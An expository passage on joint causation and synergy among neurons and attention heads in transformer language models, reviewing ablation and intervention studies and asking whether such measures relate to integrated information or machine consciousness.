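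A rectified unit subtracts a threshold *b* from the sum and replaces negative results with zero, so its output is max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *b*). If *b* is 0, none of the four results is negative and the unit only adds. If *b* is 1, each input alone brings the total to zero, and only the two together produce an output. The same component can therefore aggregate its inputs at one moment and produce a joint effect at another, depending on whether their sum is above or below its threshold. Many transformers use a smooth curve instead of a sharp corner, which makes the difference between aggregation and joint effect one of degree.

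Attention multiplies signals. For each token, an attention head calculates three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each available token to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The table's example has two earlier tokens. The first has a score of 2.2 if both the query and its key are on and 0 otherwise, while the second always has a score of 0. The first token's weight is therefore e²·²/(e²·² + 1), or about 0.9, when both are on, and 0.5 otherwise. The output equals this weight because the first token's value is 1 and the second's is 0. If the first value were also 0, the output would always be 0, so the query, the key and the value all act together.

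By contrast, the attention heads within a layer only add their outputs to a running total that later layers use. They have no joint effect on that total, just as two neurons have no joint effect on an electromagnetic field, but they can have a joint effect on the later layers.

### One pass and the loop

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, which turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. Given "The capital of France is", a good model predicts "Paris". Changing "France" to "Italy", or "capital" to "currency", changes the prediction, so it depends on the two words together. A forward pass contains many joint effects like this one. But its signals travel only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so according to Tononi's theory the network has no integrated information.

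To write more than one token, the program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. This creates a loop from output to input, but the loop carries little information. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), while the layers contain many thousands of numbers. Models also store the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time. Storing them doesn't add information to the loop, because each layer uses only the keys and values it calculated earlier, so nothing stored at a higher layer returns to a lower one.

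The narrowness of the loop matters to theories that require a lasting state. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that at each generation step, language models reactivate the patterns that correspond to emotions, rather than maintaining them through recurrent activity.

Joint causation does not require the loop that feeds each output token back into the model, but the loop makes the causal chains longer. Once the model has written "Paris", that token and the rest of the text jointly affect what follows. The next prediction would depend on the token in the same way if a person wrote it on paper, waited a week and typed it back in. By the counterfactual conditions, the paper would then be part of the whole. Integrated information theory avoids this result by applying its calculation to the hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that one small network has a Φ of 391.25 ibits,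 whereas the Φ of a 117-unit computer that simulates it stays below 6 ibits.

### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. They gave the models six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to imagining how people might adapt to life under water. While a model wrote 100 tokens, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, a single number for the size of its response. For the DeepSeek model, they used larger blocks called experts instead of heads. For every pair of heads or experts, they calculated how much information the two carried only in combination, both at one token and at the next.

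The heads with the most synergy relative to redundancy were in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the first and last layers. In another model, this pattern was absent at first and appeared gradually during training. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare it with the human brain, where synergy is highest in regions far from the senses and the muscles.

These measurements are correlations. All the heads process the same text, so two heads can jointly predict what happens at the next token without jointly causing it. Measuring only the size of a response also ignores its content, so a head could add an entirely different vector of the same length to the running total and the measurement would be the same. Riedl and Rosas point out that the results concern only pairs. With six or more sources, a full decomposition has too many terms to calculate.

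The researchers also intervened on the models. Switching off heads in order of their synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and noise in the redundant heads reduced accuracy least. They also trained only half the heads of a small mathematical model at a time. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half worked better than training a random half (by 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by 5). With supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions, the choice of half made no difference.

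This is causal evidence that the synergistic heads matter, but not yet that they act jointly, since removing several heads that each did an important job alone would also cause great damage. Position may also explain part of the result, because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. Removing them disables the middle of the network, whereas random removal spreads the damage across layers. Removing high-synergy and low-synergy heads from the same layer and comparing the damage would separate the influence of synergy from that of position.

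Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reached a different result for groups of three heads. He gave GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama 500 mathematics problems, recorded which tokens each head weighted most heavily, and found redundancy in every such group he examined. For GPT-2 and BERT he looked only at the first layer, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues would also expect redundancy.

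The apparent redundancy may have a simpler explanation, however. Pairs of heads in BERT shared about 6.215 units of information, the natural logarithm of 500 and so the most that 500 examples can give. A head reaches this limit if its pattern is different for every example. Any head's pattern then identifies the example, so all the heads look redundant whatever they do. Bouchaffra's measure is correlational, but he also removed heads. Removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest importance scores raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing a random 20% raised it to about 38. The scores left out groups of three heads, so these removals don't test whether those groups are redundant.

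### Interventions on groups of heads

Researchers can test for joint causation more directly by changing several heads at once. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) studied ten heads that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They measured the model's error for all 1,024 combinations of active and masked heads, then calculated each pair's interaction contrast for every setting of the other eight. A pair's synergy is its highest positive contrast, and its redundancy is the size of its most negative contrast.

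Keeping synergy and redundancy as separate numbers avoids the averaging that could hide the interaction in the earlier neuron with three inputs and a threshold of 2. Aghilar and colleagues' method gives any two of its inputs a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1, which fits, since sometimes both are needed and sometimes either is enough. In GPT-2, the method distinguished pairs of heads that work together from backup heads that do the same job. These results are causal because they come from interventions. But each additional head doubles the number of combinations, so with more than a few dozen heads, researchers can only test a sample of them.

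*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) applies a similar contrast to models that process images and text. It compares a head's response when both image and text are informative with its response when only one is. The comparison varies the model's input, so it shows whether image and text act together on a head, but not whether heads act together on the answer.

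He and colleagues looked for minimal sufficient sets in much the same sentence task. They ran a model on one sentence and replaced the output of chosen heads with what those heads had produced for a sentence with a different answer. A set counted as sufficient if the model switched to the other answer for more than 90 per cent of sentences. The smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 contained three of its 144 heads. In five models with the same design but different random starting points, it contained only two, although all six models were about 99 per cent accurate.

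The number of heads needed also changed during training. In one run of another model, Pythia-160m, the smallest sufficient set that the researchers found grew from one head to five. The share of sentences for which the best single head was enough fell from 93 to 29 per cent, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent. If these sets are wholes, a model can change from one kind of whole to another while its behaviour hardly changes.

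Some of these sets may not be wholes, though. Suppose one head alone determines the answer for 60 per cent of sentences and another head alone does so for a different 35 per cent. The two heads pass the 90 per cent mark only together, but they never act jointly on any one sentence. To find joint causes, one would have to look for the minimal sufficient sets for each sentence separately.

The method scales to large networks. He and colleagues applied it to seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some small set of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each claim. The number of trials depends mainly on how close a set's success rate is to the cut-off, and halving that distance multiplies the number by about four. Proving that no smaller set would be enough is harder, and for pairs it took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials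 per model.

### From a score to an experience

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mention that the regions of the human brain with the most synergy are also the most vulnerable when people lose consciousness. This does not show that synergy in a language model is a sign of consciousness too. In people, researchers can check a measure against what the person reports, but a language model learns from human writing, so it would produce similar reports whether or not it had any experience, as He and colleagues observe. No independent evidence connects any of these scores with experience in a machine.

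Heads are also parts of a program, not of a chip. The same model can run on one processor or on dozens, in sequence or in parallel, and its heads would have the same synergy. A theory that requires physical grounding has to consider the events in the hardware, which none of these studies measured. Finding joint causes in the hardware would still be little evidence that a network is conscious, because every processor contains AND gates and so even a pocket calculator has joint effects.

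He and colleagues built twin networks like those in the unfolding argument: a looped network of four noisy units with a φₛ of 0.28 bits, and a one-way chain with a φₛ of zero. Watching a single inner unit for about 17 trials is typically enough to identify the looped network with odds of 20 to 1, but knowing the wiring still does not show whether the loop matters for experience.

*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) goes furthest in connecting a score with consciousness. It rewards a language model during training for producing tokens with high intrinsic information. The researchers chose this quantity because Φ would take too long to compute, and they state that such features do not imply that the model is conscious. The calculation treats each token as the current state of a system, but a token is a piece of the model's output, not a physical part that acts on other parts.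 This training can raise the text's score, but signals still travel through the model in only one direction during each forward pass.
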